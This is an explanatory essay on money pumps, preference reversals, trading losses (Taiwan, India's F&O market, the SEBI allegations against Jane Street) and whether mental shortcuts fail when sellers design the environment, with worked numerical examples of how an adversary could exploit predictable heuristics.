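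In an ordinary market, only some errors lose money. Suppose a ticket is worth $4 to a bidder, but she bids $6 for it in an auction where someone else's bid sets the price. If the price is $7, she buys nothing and loses nothing. If it is $3, she buys the ticket and gains $1. She loses money only if the price falls between $4 and $6, so she may overbid many times before she has any reason to stop.

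A 1996 experiment by David Grether and James Cox seemed to show that markets correct preference reversals, which became less common over five rounds of auctions. Participants named their selling prices, and the one who asked least sold at the second-lowest price. With more than three sellers, that price is below what the typical seller asks. Loomes and colleagues point out that sellers who copied the last price would therefore ask for less each time, and would lower their price most for the $-bet, because it has the widest range of plausible values. Reversals would then become less common even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets that controlled for this copying, the gap between people's buying and selling prices narrowed with experience, but preference reversals did not become rarer.

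When people base their valuations on the prices they see, whoever chooses which prices to show them can also influence them more easily. Loomes and colleagues cite an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which arbitrary numbers kept affecting people's valuations even in repeated markets.

An adversary can also keep people from learning by trading with each person only once. In Cherry and colleagues' experiment, a third of choices reversed at first and fewer than 5% after nine rounds. At those rates, a trader would find more than six times as many profitable reversals among newcomers as among people who had been through nine rounds. He might not need to ask for their prices beforehand. In the casino, 38% of the good pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed showed the expected reversal and 5% showed the opposite, so a trader who knew nothing about a player would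 still know which ticket to sell first. But he would have to guess both prices, and the trade would fail if he asked too much for the first ticket or offered too little for the second.

Some losses are hard to notice. The student in Lichtenstein's interview agreed to pay 550 points for a bet worth about 385 on average. If Lichtenstein had simply sold it to him, she would have gained 165 points on average, more than the 149 she made by completing the pump. The student would have lost the bet 25 times in 36, but he already knew that he would probably lose, so he would not have learned from losing that he had paid too much. Lichtenstein could have lost points to a single buyer, but with thousands of buyers her profit per bet would have been close to the average.

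Like the coherent bettor who overrated heads, a buyer with consistent preferences can still lose money this way. That supports Arkes and colleagues' view that accuracy matters more than coherence, but the buyer gets no clear signal to learn from.

It is unclear how often people would really pay such prices. The pump works by selling a bet to someone at the price she named as its owner, but people usually ask more for a bet they own than they would pay to get it. In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 66 students for the highest price they would pay for each bet, using somewhat smaller bets. The students' offers for the $-bets averaged 4 cents below what the bets were worth. Reversals still occurred, mainly because the students offered even less for the P-bets, but a seller of $-bets would have made no money at those prices. The student in the interview accepted the 550-point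 price while an experimenter was pressing him to be consistent, and a stranger selling the same bet might have got less from him.

An adversary might instead change the trap once people have learned to avoid it. People applied what they had learned to new lotteries, which suggests that it would be difficult to trap them again with close copies of the original trade. But Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer in which market experience eliminated the usual reversal and made the opposite one more common, so that more people chose the $-bet but put a higher price on the P-bet. A trader could exploit those people by selling them the P-bet first. The experimenters attributed the result to a feature of their procedure, so it may not be general. People also reverse their preferences when they judge two items side by side instead of one at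 a time, and Arkes and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested whether those reversals survive losing trades.

### The money pump at the supermarket

All these experiments used gambles, which most people seldom price. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) examines food shopping for inconsistency and calculates how much money it could cost shoppers. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) illustrates the method with an example. In one week bread costs $1 and cheese $2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for $5. In another week bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and she buys two loaves and one cheese, also for $5. Each week she passes up the other week's basket, which would have cost her $4, so no stable ranking of the two baskets explains her choices.

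If the prices kept alternating, an arbitrageur could buy each basket in the week when it cost $4 and sell it to her for $5 in the week when she wanted it. For baskets *x* and *x′* bought at prices *p* and *p′*, his gain is

*p* · (*x* − *x′*) + *p′* · (*x′* − *x*),

where *p* · *x* means the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. Here the gain is $1 + $1 = $2. The *money pump index* divides it by what the shopper spent, so hers is $2 out of $10, or 20%. Longer cycles of purchases work in the same way.

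Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of checkout records from 494 households in an American city. At some point, 396 of them bought food in a way that no stable preferences could explain. But the index was typically only about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Poorer, older and less educated households had larger inconsistencies, so an adversary who could choose its customers would find more to take from them.

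Even 6% may be too high an estimate of the shoppers' inconsistency. The shelf prices in the records sometimes differed from what people paid, and Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that such errors explained the whole pattern. They acknowledge that their test is weak, because irrational shoppers tend to pass it. Nobody actually took the $12.80 from these households. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur "a fictional character", and a real one would have to know what each family was going to buy, store the food, and persuade the family to buy from him.

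Lanier and colleagues show that a money pump can exist even when a shopper has a good reason for her choices. Suppose she buys one unit each of two festive foods when both cost $1, and two of each during the holidays, when both cost $2. An arbitrageur trading against her would lose $2 in the first period and gain $4 in the second. He ends up $2 ahead, though she only bought more food at a time of year when it was more expensive. Lanier and colleagues therefore also calculate the most an arbitrageur could make without losing money in any period. That amount is still $2 for the shopper with the bread and cheese, but zero for the holiday shopper.

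They also prove that this amount is the least money the shopper must have wasted, whatever stable preferences she had, if she could never spend more in a period than she did. The bread-and-cheese shopper wasted $2 by buying each basket in the wrong week, whether or not anyone else profited. An adversary could profit from that waste only by acting as a middleman between her and the shop.

Households are hard to study because two people with different tastes may take turns shopping. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* avoids this problem by using ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people who lived alone. It also examines choices between payment plans by 102 students. Most people in both groups chose consistently enough to leave little doubt about which option they preferred.

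Like the money pump index, that study covers shoppers at stores that set prices without predicting how each shopper would respond. A seller who could predict a shopper's responses and set prices for that shopper accordingly might take more money than any of these measurements suggest, even from someone whose choices are perfectly consistent.

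## Investors trading against better forecasters, from 1990

Investors who buy shares on a stock exchange often buy them from professionals who forecast prices for a living. Economists have long argued that such trades move money from poor forecasters to good ones. In 1953 Milton Friedman used this argument to play down the harm ill-informed speculators can do. He reasoned that they could disturb prices only by buying high and selling low, which would lose them money.

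### How a better forecaster pulls ahead

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Before each toss, investors can buy tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. Ann believes the true probability, 0.6, and Ben believes 0.5. Each starts with $100 and spends all their money on tickets before each toss.

Ann and Ben both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their money is worth the same to them however rich they are. Investors with this preference do best by dividing their money in proportion to their beliefs. Ann spends $60 on heads tickets and $40 on tails tickets, and Ben spends $50 on each. Since the tickets must pay out exactly the $200 that went in, a heads ticket costs 55 cents and a tails ticket 45 cents. After heads, Ann has $109.09 and Ben has $90.91. After tails, she has $88.89 and he has $111.11.

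Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These factors stay the same on later tosses, because the ticket price cancels out of the ratio. The logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per toss. At that rate, the ratio doubles about every 34 tosses. Luck matters for a while, and Ben is still ahead after 34 tosses about a quarter of the time. After 340 tosses his chance of being ahead is about 3%, and Ann typically has some 900 times as much money as he does.

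The general formula uses *relative entropy*, which measures how far a belief *q* is from the true probabilities *p*. It is the sum of *p*(*s*) × ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)) over all outcomes *s*, and it is zero only when the belief is exactly right. The logarithm of the wealth ratio grows on average by Ben's relative entropy minus Ann's, which here is 0.020 − 0. Ann can win without being exactly right, as long as her relative entropy is lower than Ben's. If she believed 0.7, hers would be about 0.023, and Ben would slowly overtake her.

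This result depends on Ann and Ben saving at the same rate. If Ann kept 95% of her wealth after each toss and Ben kept 97%, his higher saving would slightly outweigh her better forecasts. According to Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that when everyone saves at the same rate, investors who maximise expected log wealth end up with all the wealth, but if nobody invests that way, the best forecasters do not necessarily become the richest. Sandroni let investors choose how much to save and found that those with less accurate beliefs lose out if everyone is equally patient.

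The market must also be *complete*, meaning that people can trade on every event that matters to them. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that only patience and beliefs determine who survives in the long run in such a market. In an incomplete market, attitudes to risk can matter too, and a poor forecaster may survive. Blume and Easley later showed that even in complete markets an investor can meet the survival conditions in these papers and still be wiped out. The coin example also leaves out fees and wages. A real investor can replace lost money from a salary.

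Ann wins because she knows more about the coin. She never has to predict what Ben will do, so her profit is not evidence that she can exploit him by modelling him.

### How misinformed traders can survive

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, answered Friedman with a model in which "noise traders", who treat worthless signals as information, can earn more on average than well-informed investors. In the model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. One always costs $1, because anyone can create it or cash it in at that price. The other exists in a fixed quantity, so its price moves with the noise traders' moods.

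Suppose their gloom pushes the second asset down to 90 cents. A well-informed investor knows that it pays as much as the $1 asset, but he will have to sell it fairly soon. By then the noise traders may be gloomier still and the price may be 80 cents, so he buys only a little. This risk keeps the price low and the average return high. Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the asset and so collect more of that return. Their average advantage over well-informed investors is

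*ρ* − (1 + *r*)²(*ρ*² + *σ*²) / (2*γμσ*²),

where *ρ* is how far they overestimate next period's price on average, *σ*² is the variance of that error, *r* is the dividend, *γ* measures everyone's dislike of risk, and *μ* is the noise traders' share of all investors. The advantage can be positive only for moderate optimists. Pessimists hold too little of the asset, and extreme optimists bid its price up until the extra return is gone. Noise traders also lose by buying most heavily when other noise traders are buying.

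A higher average return doesn't make these traders better off, because they take more risk than they would if they understood it. De Long and colleagues warn that they might end up "poor virtually for certain" even if their average wealth is high. A bet that multiplies a person's wealth by either 1.8 or 0.4, with equal odds, shows how this can happen. Average wealth grows by 10% a round, but someone who wins half the time loses about 15% a round. After many rounds, a few people are very rich and nearly everyone else has almost nothing.

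In this model, the well-informed investor knows exactly how the noise traders are mistaken today, but he can't predict their mood tomorrow. That uncertainty limits how much he will bet against them, much as choosing by coin flip protects a player in matching pennies. A rival who could forecast their moods could bet far more. The protection also depends on the investor having a short horizon, because one who can wait for the price to recover faces less risk.

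De Long and colleagues also asked whether noise traders would die out if new investors copied successful strategies. Noise trading can survive if new investors copy whichever strategy recently earned the most, but it dwindles if they also take account of risk. Even then, professionals don't need the same people to keep losing, because new noise traders keep arriving. De Long and colleagues call this the P. T. Barnum rule ("a noise trader is born every minute").

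### What individual traders lose

In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2009) studied every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1995 to 1999, using records with information on who made each one. They compared how share prices moved after individuals bought and after they sold. Trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, or about 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP.

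Two-thirds of that loss was commissions and transaction taxes. Another 7% came from moving in and out of the market at bad times. The remaining 27%, about one percentage point a year, came from buying shares that did worse than the ones they sold. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from their trades.

Nearly all the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, meaning orders priced to execute immediately. Institutions made short-term profits by leaving orders in the market for impatient traders to accept, and longer-term profits from their own aggressive orders. The longer-term profits suggest that institutions knew more about the companies. The short-term profits depend more on how individuals behave, but a firm can earn them by posting a price and waiting, without modeling anyone in detail.

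Individuals in India have lost heavily on futures and options, which are derivatives, or contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or an index. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, and a put option gives the right to sell at one. Patankar and Rath (2026) studied these traders for the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*. The table combines results reported in Prokerala's *SEBI curbs retail F&O losses by 18 pc in FY26* (2026) and by Outlook Business and Outlook Money.

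| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals trading | 9.81 million | 7.86 million |
| Share who lost money | 90.9% | 87.7% |
| Combined net loss | ₹1,118 billion | ₹917 billion |
| Average net loss | ₹113,913 | ₹116,654 |
| Average trading costs | ₹26,027 | ₹31,628 |

SEBI tightened its rules from November 2024, for example by requiring larger contracts. Combined losses then fell by 18%, but the number of traders fell by 20%, and those who stayed lost slightly more on average. The rules seem to have reduced losses mainly by keeping people out.

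Trading costs came to ₹249 billion in the second year, according to EconoTimes' *India Regulator Finds 87.7% of Individual Equity-Derivatives Traders Lost Money in FY26* (2026). They made up 27% of the net loss, a much smaller share than in Taiwan. The remaining ₹668 billion went to other kinds of trader, because one side's gain on a derivative, before costs, is the other side's loss. Talukdar's *Proprietary traders' derivatives profits fall in FY26, says Sebi study* (2026) reports gross profits of ₹445 billion for proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, and ₹139 billion for foreign portfolio investors.

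Few losing traders seem to improve with experience. About 90% of those who lost money two years running and kept trading lost again the next year, according to Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*. That figure excludes everyone who learned the lesson and quit. Business Today's *87.7% of F&O traders lost money in FY26 despite SEBI curbs* (2026) also reports that years of experience gave little protection. Most people in the money-pump experiments corrected themselves within a few rounds, but an options trader wins some bets by luck and can easily mistake a good month for skill.

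### Separating prediction from other causes of loss

Trading costs are the easiest cause of losses to separate from the others. Outlook Money reports that in India they moved about 440,000 traders from profit to loss. About 82% of traders would have lost money even without costs.

Overconfidence makes people trade too much, which raises their costs. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders did about equally well. Their brokers profited from every trade without having to forecast anything.

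Some people may knowingly pay for excitement. Xiaohui Gao and Tse-Chun Lin found in 2015 that when Taiwan's lottery had an unusually large jackpot, people traded less in the kinds of shares that individual investors favour. Options also suit gamblers, because a small payment can bring a large gain. The total loss among traders in India is therefore better evidence that someone took advantage of them than the large share who lost money. In a fair lottery with a one-in-ten chance of winning, 90% of players would also lose, but the winners' gains would cancel out their losses.

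The Indian traders' results don't look much like a lottery player's many small losses and occasional big win either. Nearly 79% of those who had both winning and losing quarters gained less in an average winning quarter than they lost in an average losing one, according to The New Indian Express' *Options trading dominating market, retail losses still high* (2026). People who cash in small gains and hold on to losing positions would produce this pattern, and so would people who sell options, which usually brings in a little money and occasionally costs a lot.

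SEBI's figures show who gained, but not how they did it. Professionals could have earned much of the ₹668 billion by knowing what an option was worth and trading with anyone who offered a better price. They would have needed to predict the index, as Ann predicts the coin, but not the people they traded with. To isolate the value of modelling people, a researcher would have to compare firms that knew the same amount about the index but differed in how well they could predict other traders.

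### The Jane Street case

Jane Street's trading in India comes closer to the question, because SEBI, India's securities regulator, accuses the American trading firm of profiting from the way other traders respond to prices. On 3 July 2025 SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street from the Indian market. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (National Stock Exchange of India, 2025) uses 17 January 2024 as its main example, when options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, were due to expire.

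That day about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares in the index. Most options traders therefore took the index level from a much smaller market. SEBI describes what happened next as follows:

1. In the morning, Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion of the banks' shares and futures, accounting for 15–25% of trading in most of them. In the first eight minutes, the index rose by about 600 points.
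2. The higher index made calls dearer and puts cheaper. During the same morning, Jane Street sold calls and bought puts, adding a bet against the index equivalent to ₹321 billion, more than seven times its purchases of shares and futures.
3. From late morning, it sold the shares and futures again, and the index fell.
4. It lost ₹616 million on the shares and futures and made ₹7.35 billion on the options.

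If SEBI is right, the plan required very little modelling, because Jane Street had to predict only that options traders would trust the index. It also needed enough money to move the index for a few hours, which let it control the information those traders relied on. SEBI alleges that the firm used the same method on 14 other days, and that on another six it used a related one, pushing the index shortly before the close. It puts the illegal gains over all 21 days at ₹48.4 billion, then about $570 million. The exchange warned the firm in February 2025, and SEBI says the suspicious trading resumed that May.

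Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI in 2024 that it had traded to "manage overall delta", meaning to control how much it would gain or lose when the index moved. Buying shares offsets a bet against the index, but on 17 January the shares and futures offset less than a seventh of the position the firm added that morning. In October 2026 its lawyer argued that the bank shares had risen when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). SEBI's own example gives this defence some support, because ICICI Bank's share price fell slightly during the morning even though Jane Street was only buying and accounted for almost a quarter of the trading in it. SEBI responds that everyone else's trades were pushing the price down.

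No court has decided who is right. The trading ban lapsed once Jane Street put the disputed money in escrow, but an order not to engage in manipulation stayed in force (SEBI, *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order*, 2025). By early October 2026 the firm had still not resumed trading in India. It was asking the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of SEBI's records, and SEBI replied that the firm had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). On 9 December the tribunal ordered SEBI to hand over missing trading logs and anonymised details of orders on the other side of the firm's trades, but refused most of the firm's other requests (Joshi, *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs*). SEBI's investigation is still open, and the regulator has not yet issued the notice that begins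 formal proceedings.

Even if every allegation is true, manipulation by Jane Street explains little of what Indian traders lose. SEBI suggested it might account for part of the losses between 2021 and 2024, when 93% of individual traders lost money. But individuals lost ₹917 billion in the year to March 2026, nineteen times the alleged gains, and Jane Street was absent from the market for almost nine months of that year. SEBI's order also does not dispute most of Jane Street's profits. The alleged gains up to March 2025 are about a tenth of the ₹433 billion the firm made on Indian index options from January 2023 to that date.

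### Holding the whole market

An investor can avoid most of these losses with an index fund, which holds all the shares in an index, usually in proportion to their market value, and seldom trades. Before costs, all investors in a market together earn the market's return. Someone who holds a proportional share of the whole market earns that return too, so active traders must also earn it on average. If one active trader beats the market, another does worse than the market, and the index investor is not on the other side of the trade.

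The coin bet works the same way. Suppose a third person, Cath, always buys one heads ticket with every tails ticket. Each pair costs $1 (55 + 45 cents) and pays $1 whichever way the coin lands, so she never gains or loses, however well Ann predicts the result. Cath doesn't have to know the odds or notice that Ann knows more than she does.

Index funds have to trade when the index changes. They publish their rules, so other traders can buy a share before the funds do and sell it to them at a higher price. Antti Petajisto estimated in 2011 that this had cost funds tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at least 0.2% a year. The funds are almost perfectly predictable, but because they trade so little, they lose far less than the 3.8 percentage points that trading cost individuals in Taiwan. A predictable investor's losses depend heavily on how often others can trade against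 them.

For ordinary savers, then, losses to better forecasters are avoidable, because they can stop trading against them and still earn a return on their shares. People who trade derivatives for profit can stop too. About two million fewer Indians traded them in the second year of SEBI's study, and the number of newcomers fell by roughly 40%. But people have to suspect that they are the worse forecasters before they see a reason to stop, and overconfident people are the least likely to suspect it. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that when people's beliefs differ, borrowing limits, trading costs and other restrictions sometimes leave them better off.

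"Buy the whole market and leave it alone" is itself a heuristic. An investor needs very little time or skill to follow it, but she still depends on someone offering a cheap fund that actually holds the whole market.

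## Whether mental shortcuts fail when others design the surroundings, from 1996

"Buy the whole market" works because active traders as a group cannot beat the market. Since the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that many mental shortcuts likewise succeed because they suit the environment in which people use them. They call such shortcuts *ecologically rational*, even when the shortcuts break the rules of logic or probability theory. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) objects that research on biases treated those rules as a universal norm. In a review with Arkes and Hertwig, he found little evidence that inconsistency costs people money, which supports the same view.

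### Guessing which city is larger

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a heuristic called Take The Best on the quiz question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. People answer from memory using cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population, such as having a football team in the top league. A cue's *validity* is the share of pairs in which the city it favours is larger, counting only pairs where it favours one. The football cue had a validity of 87%.

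Someone choosing between Hamburg and Heidelberg would use the heuristic as follows:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she picks that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. She has heard of both, so she turns to the most valid cue, whether a city is the national capital. Neither is.
3. She tries the next cue, whether a city has hosted a major exposition, but she doesn't know the answer for either.
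4. The next cue is football. Hamburg has a top-league team and Heidelberg does not, so she picks Hamburg and stops.

She ignores universities, railway lines and everything else she knows, even if all of it favours Heidelberg.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and gave them all 3,403 possible questions about Germany's 83 largest cities. Take The Best answered 65.8% correctly on average. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together, scored 65.7%, even though its weights were calculated from the true populations. Take The Best looked up about six of a possible 20 pieces of information per question.

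Knowing less could even help. In a survey of 26 Chicago students, cities they had heard of were larger than cities they hadn't in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who has heard of half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use recognition to pick the larger city in about half the pairs and has to guess the rest. She gets 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%, right. Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about them has to guess every time and gets only 50%.

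The order of the questions also mattered. The researchers first paired the largest city with every other city, then did the same with the next largest, and so on. With that order, an even simpler rule, which starts with whichever cue settled the previous question, beat the other methods by about ten percentage points. Its lead vanished when they reran the test in random order. The researchers had helped the rule by accident, and someone who knew the rule could presumably look for an order that hurts it.

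### Why ignoring information can help

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a stricter comparison, in which each method had to predict cases it had not learned from. It covered 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Take The Best used an average of 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7. Regression matched the cases it had already seen more closely, but Take The Best predicted new ones better.

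They explain this by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the data that no method can predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but with few observations it also fits the noise, which raises its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with 30 noisy temperature readings from an invented town. A curve too simple to follow the true pattern predicted better than a very flexible one that could follow it exactly.

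Leaving noise aside, suppose two people forecast the temperature. One always guesses 1° too high. The other is right on average but always misses by 3°, either too high or too low. Their average squared errors are 1 and 9, so the biased forecaster is much more accurate. But an adversary can plan around her constant error, and can't plan around erratic ones like the guesses about old furniture. A simple rule can therefore reduce a person's errors while making the remaining ones easier to predict.

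Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that no heuristic is good or bad in itself. In one artificial environment, Take The Best did worse than a version that allowed for overlap between the cues, and in another it did better. But neither environment changed in response to the rule the researchers tested.

### When a seller chooses the cues

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that people can't count on this. In "The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World" (Quillette, 2021), a review of a book by Steven Pinker, he calls an environment *benign* if it contains useful cues and no one adjusts their behaviour to exploit people who rely on them. An environment is *hostile* if the cues are missing or misleading. It can turn hostile when others work out which cues people use and "arrange them for their own advantage". His examples include advertising and the extended warranty on a $150 gadget.

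Recognition works for a shopper in the first kind of environment but not in the second. Suppose she chooses between two kettles by taking the brand she has heard of. Brands become known mainly because satisfied owners recommend them, so the familiar kettle is the better one 80% of the time, as with the cities. The shop earns $5 on the better kettle of a pair and $15 on the worse one. If it puts out pairs at random, she takes the worse kettle 20% of the time, and the shop earns an average of $2 more per sale from her than from a faultless shopper, who always takes the better one.

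Now the shopkeeper finds out which brands she knows and displays only pairs in which the familiar kettle is worse. She chooses the worse kettle every time, and the shop earns an extra $10. The brands and her rule haven't changed, and the shopkeeper has told no lies. A shopkeeper who knew nothing about her could get a similar result by advertising his worst kettle until everyone had heard of it.

An adversary can rely on a person using the recognition rule. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that recognition predicted 90–100% of individual people's choices in experiments, even after the experimenters had taught them facts that pointed the other way.

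After a run of bad kettles she would probably learn to distrust familiar brands, but the shopkeeper can slow her learning by including some pairs in which the familiar brand is better. Her rule still beats guessing as long as it is right more than half the time. He can therefore offer misleading pairs 49% of the time, for an average gain of $4.90, without giving her a reason to toss a coin instead. She would do better at a shop that put out pairs at random, but she would have to compare the two shops to learn this.

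Stanovich's remedy is to override the quick, automatic response (System 1) with slower, deliberate thought (System 2). He says some people fail to do this because they can't sustain the effort, some because they accept their first answer too readily, and some because they lack the knowledge to find a better one. The kettles add another difficulty, because a shelf that someone has arranged looks just like one that nobody has arranged, so even a capable thinker may see no reason to deliberate.

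### What an efficient mind leaves unchecked

Thinking hard about every shelf would take up most of the day. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining human thought as the best possible use of limited computing power. In simplified form, the best rule *h* is the one that maximises

Σ *P*(*s*) × [*V*(*h*, *s*) − *C*(*h*, *s*)],

where *P*(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs, *V* is the value of the result and *C* is the cost of the time and thought that the rule takes. Lieder and Griffiths argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality. Gigerenzer and Brighton make a different claim, that ignoring information can improve accuracy even when looking it up costs nothing.

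Because the formula averages over situations, even a mind that follows it perfectly will leave some things unchecked. Suppose reading a phone bill line by line takes $2 worth of a customer's time, and one bill in 50 contains a $20 overcharge that she could get back. Reading each bill saves her 40 cents on average, so she is better off paying without looking. A phone company that knows this can add $20 to every bill, at least until she finds out.

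If she learns how common false charges are, she will start reading her bills once those charges cost her more than $2 a bill on average. She checks when *pL* > *c*, where *c* is the cost of checking and *p* is the probability of a false charge of *L*. So a company that wants her never to check can take at most *c* per bill on average, for example by adding $20 to one bill in ten. From a million customers, that would still come to $2 million each time it sends out bills. The company has to find out what goes unchecked only once, because customers whose time is worth about the same will skip the same checks.

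She can do better still by checking bills at random. Suppose she will leave if she catches a false charge, and her future business is worth $400 to the company. If she reads one bill in 20, a company that adds $20 to every bill gains $380 from the 19 she doesn't read and loses $400 on the one she does, so the charge is no longer profitable. Checking costs her an average of only 10 cents a bill. As in matching pennies, though, her choices have to be hard to predict. If she reads only the first bill of each new contract, a company that notices can add the charge to the second. The threat of leaving also fails if the company doesn't expect to see her again or if she has nowhere else to go.

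Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly efficient. Even someone who uses heuristics efficiently has to learn how often each situation occurs, and that knowledge may be out of date. An adversary who changes the surroundings faster than people can relearn them could cause losses that outweigh the effort people save by not checking.

### Whether people are hard to fool

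The shopkeeper never had to persuade his customer of anything, and people may be much better at protecting themselves when somebody tries to persuade them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, and if listeners believed everything, listening might soon stop being worthwhile. Since people communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners judge whom to trust well enough for both they and speakers to benefit on average. They compare this vigilance to that of pedestrians on a crowded street, who watch each other without thinking about it and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

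Young children show some of this vigilance. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by age two they often correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and have been right before. Four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert's experiments seemed to show that people believe first and doubt afterwards. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. If distracted at that point, they later tended to remember false statements as true. But in 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found no such effect with statements whose falsity might matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father". Sperber and colleagues conclude that people make the effort to check only what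 is relevant to them. If so, a liar should put the harmful part of a message where it looks least important, as the phone company hides its charge on a bill nobody reads.

Sperber and colleagues also accept that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. People need no more than a tenth of a second to judge whether a face looks trustworthy, and their judgements are quite similar when they have no time limit. A company can therefore choose salespeople whose faces look trustworthy.

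Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, later argued that people are hard to influence. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviewed evidence from psychology and social science against the long-held view that people are gullible, and his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) makes the case at length. According to Harkness's (2020) review of the book for UnHerd, Mercier found that Nazi propaganda failed to persuade most people. Mercier also cites experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were the best at working out whom to trust. Harkness suggests that people learn this by trusting others and sometimes getting hurt, which would mean that people who trust nobody don't get the chance to learn it.

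Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* describes a study that compared similar markets, such as two American states, and found that companies which doubled their advertising raised sales by an average of 1%. A company with $1 billion in sales and a $50 million advertising budget would therefore spend another $50 million to sell another $10 million worth of goods. This makes the size of the advertising industry, which Stanovich puts at $350 billion a year, poor evidence that advertisers control what people buy. But the study measures the effect of extra advertising, and the first $50 million may have raised sales much more. Freethink also reports that about 80% of French people hesitated over Covid vaccines at first, and about 80% supported them after seeing them work. That shows people responding to good evidence, but it doesn't show that they can resist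 a false message.

Mercier opens *Not Born Yesterday* by admitting that a man posing as a doctor once talked him out of twenty euros. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes his explanation that telling a respectable-looking stranger he was a fraud would have been socially awkward. The reviewer agrees with Mercier that people are not gullible by nature, but thinks the story shows that deception is common because swindlers can count on most people wanting to avoid a scene.

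The reviewer also suggests that if, as Mercier concludes, people reject messages that don't fit what they already think, they may be credulous towards messages that do. This doesn't strictly follow, but Mercier himself believes many popular mistakes spread because they seem intuitively right. Vigilance may also produce better deceivers. The review draws on work by the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans competing to convince doubtful observers put on increasingly elaborate performances.

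Mercier grants that shelf position, a small discount or an appealing advert can decide which of several nearly identical products people buy. He sees no gullibility in this, because the choice hardly matters to the buyer, but his critic sees an opening for manipulation. If two toothpastes really are the same, the company that makes the sale takes it from a rival, and the buyer loses nothing. The kettle buyer does lose, because the kettles she is choosing between only look equally good.

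### What a perfect model of the shopper would add

If Gigerenzer is right that success depends on the fit between a rule and its environment, the shopkeeper's control of the shelf should matter more than how well he predicts his customer's choices. If he could predict every choice but not arrange the shelf, he could only watch her choose well 80% of the time. If he arranges the shelf and she uses her rule 90% of the time, he gains an average of $9, compared with $10 if he could also predict every choice.

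Better prediction is more useful to an exploiter on Stanovich's account. A shopkeeper with a good enough model could find the cue that works on each customer and the moments when she is too tired or hurried to think again. Most of his profits should come from customers who seldom override their first response, since those who often do should lose much less. On the resource-rational view, his gains should come in many small sums, each close to the value of the time and effort a customer would need to check, and should be highest just after he has changed something that customers have not yet noticed.

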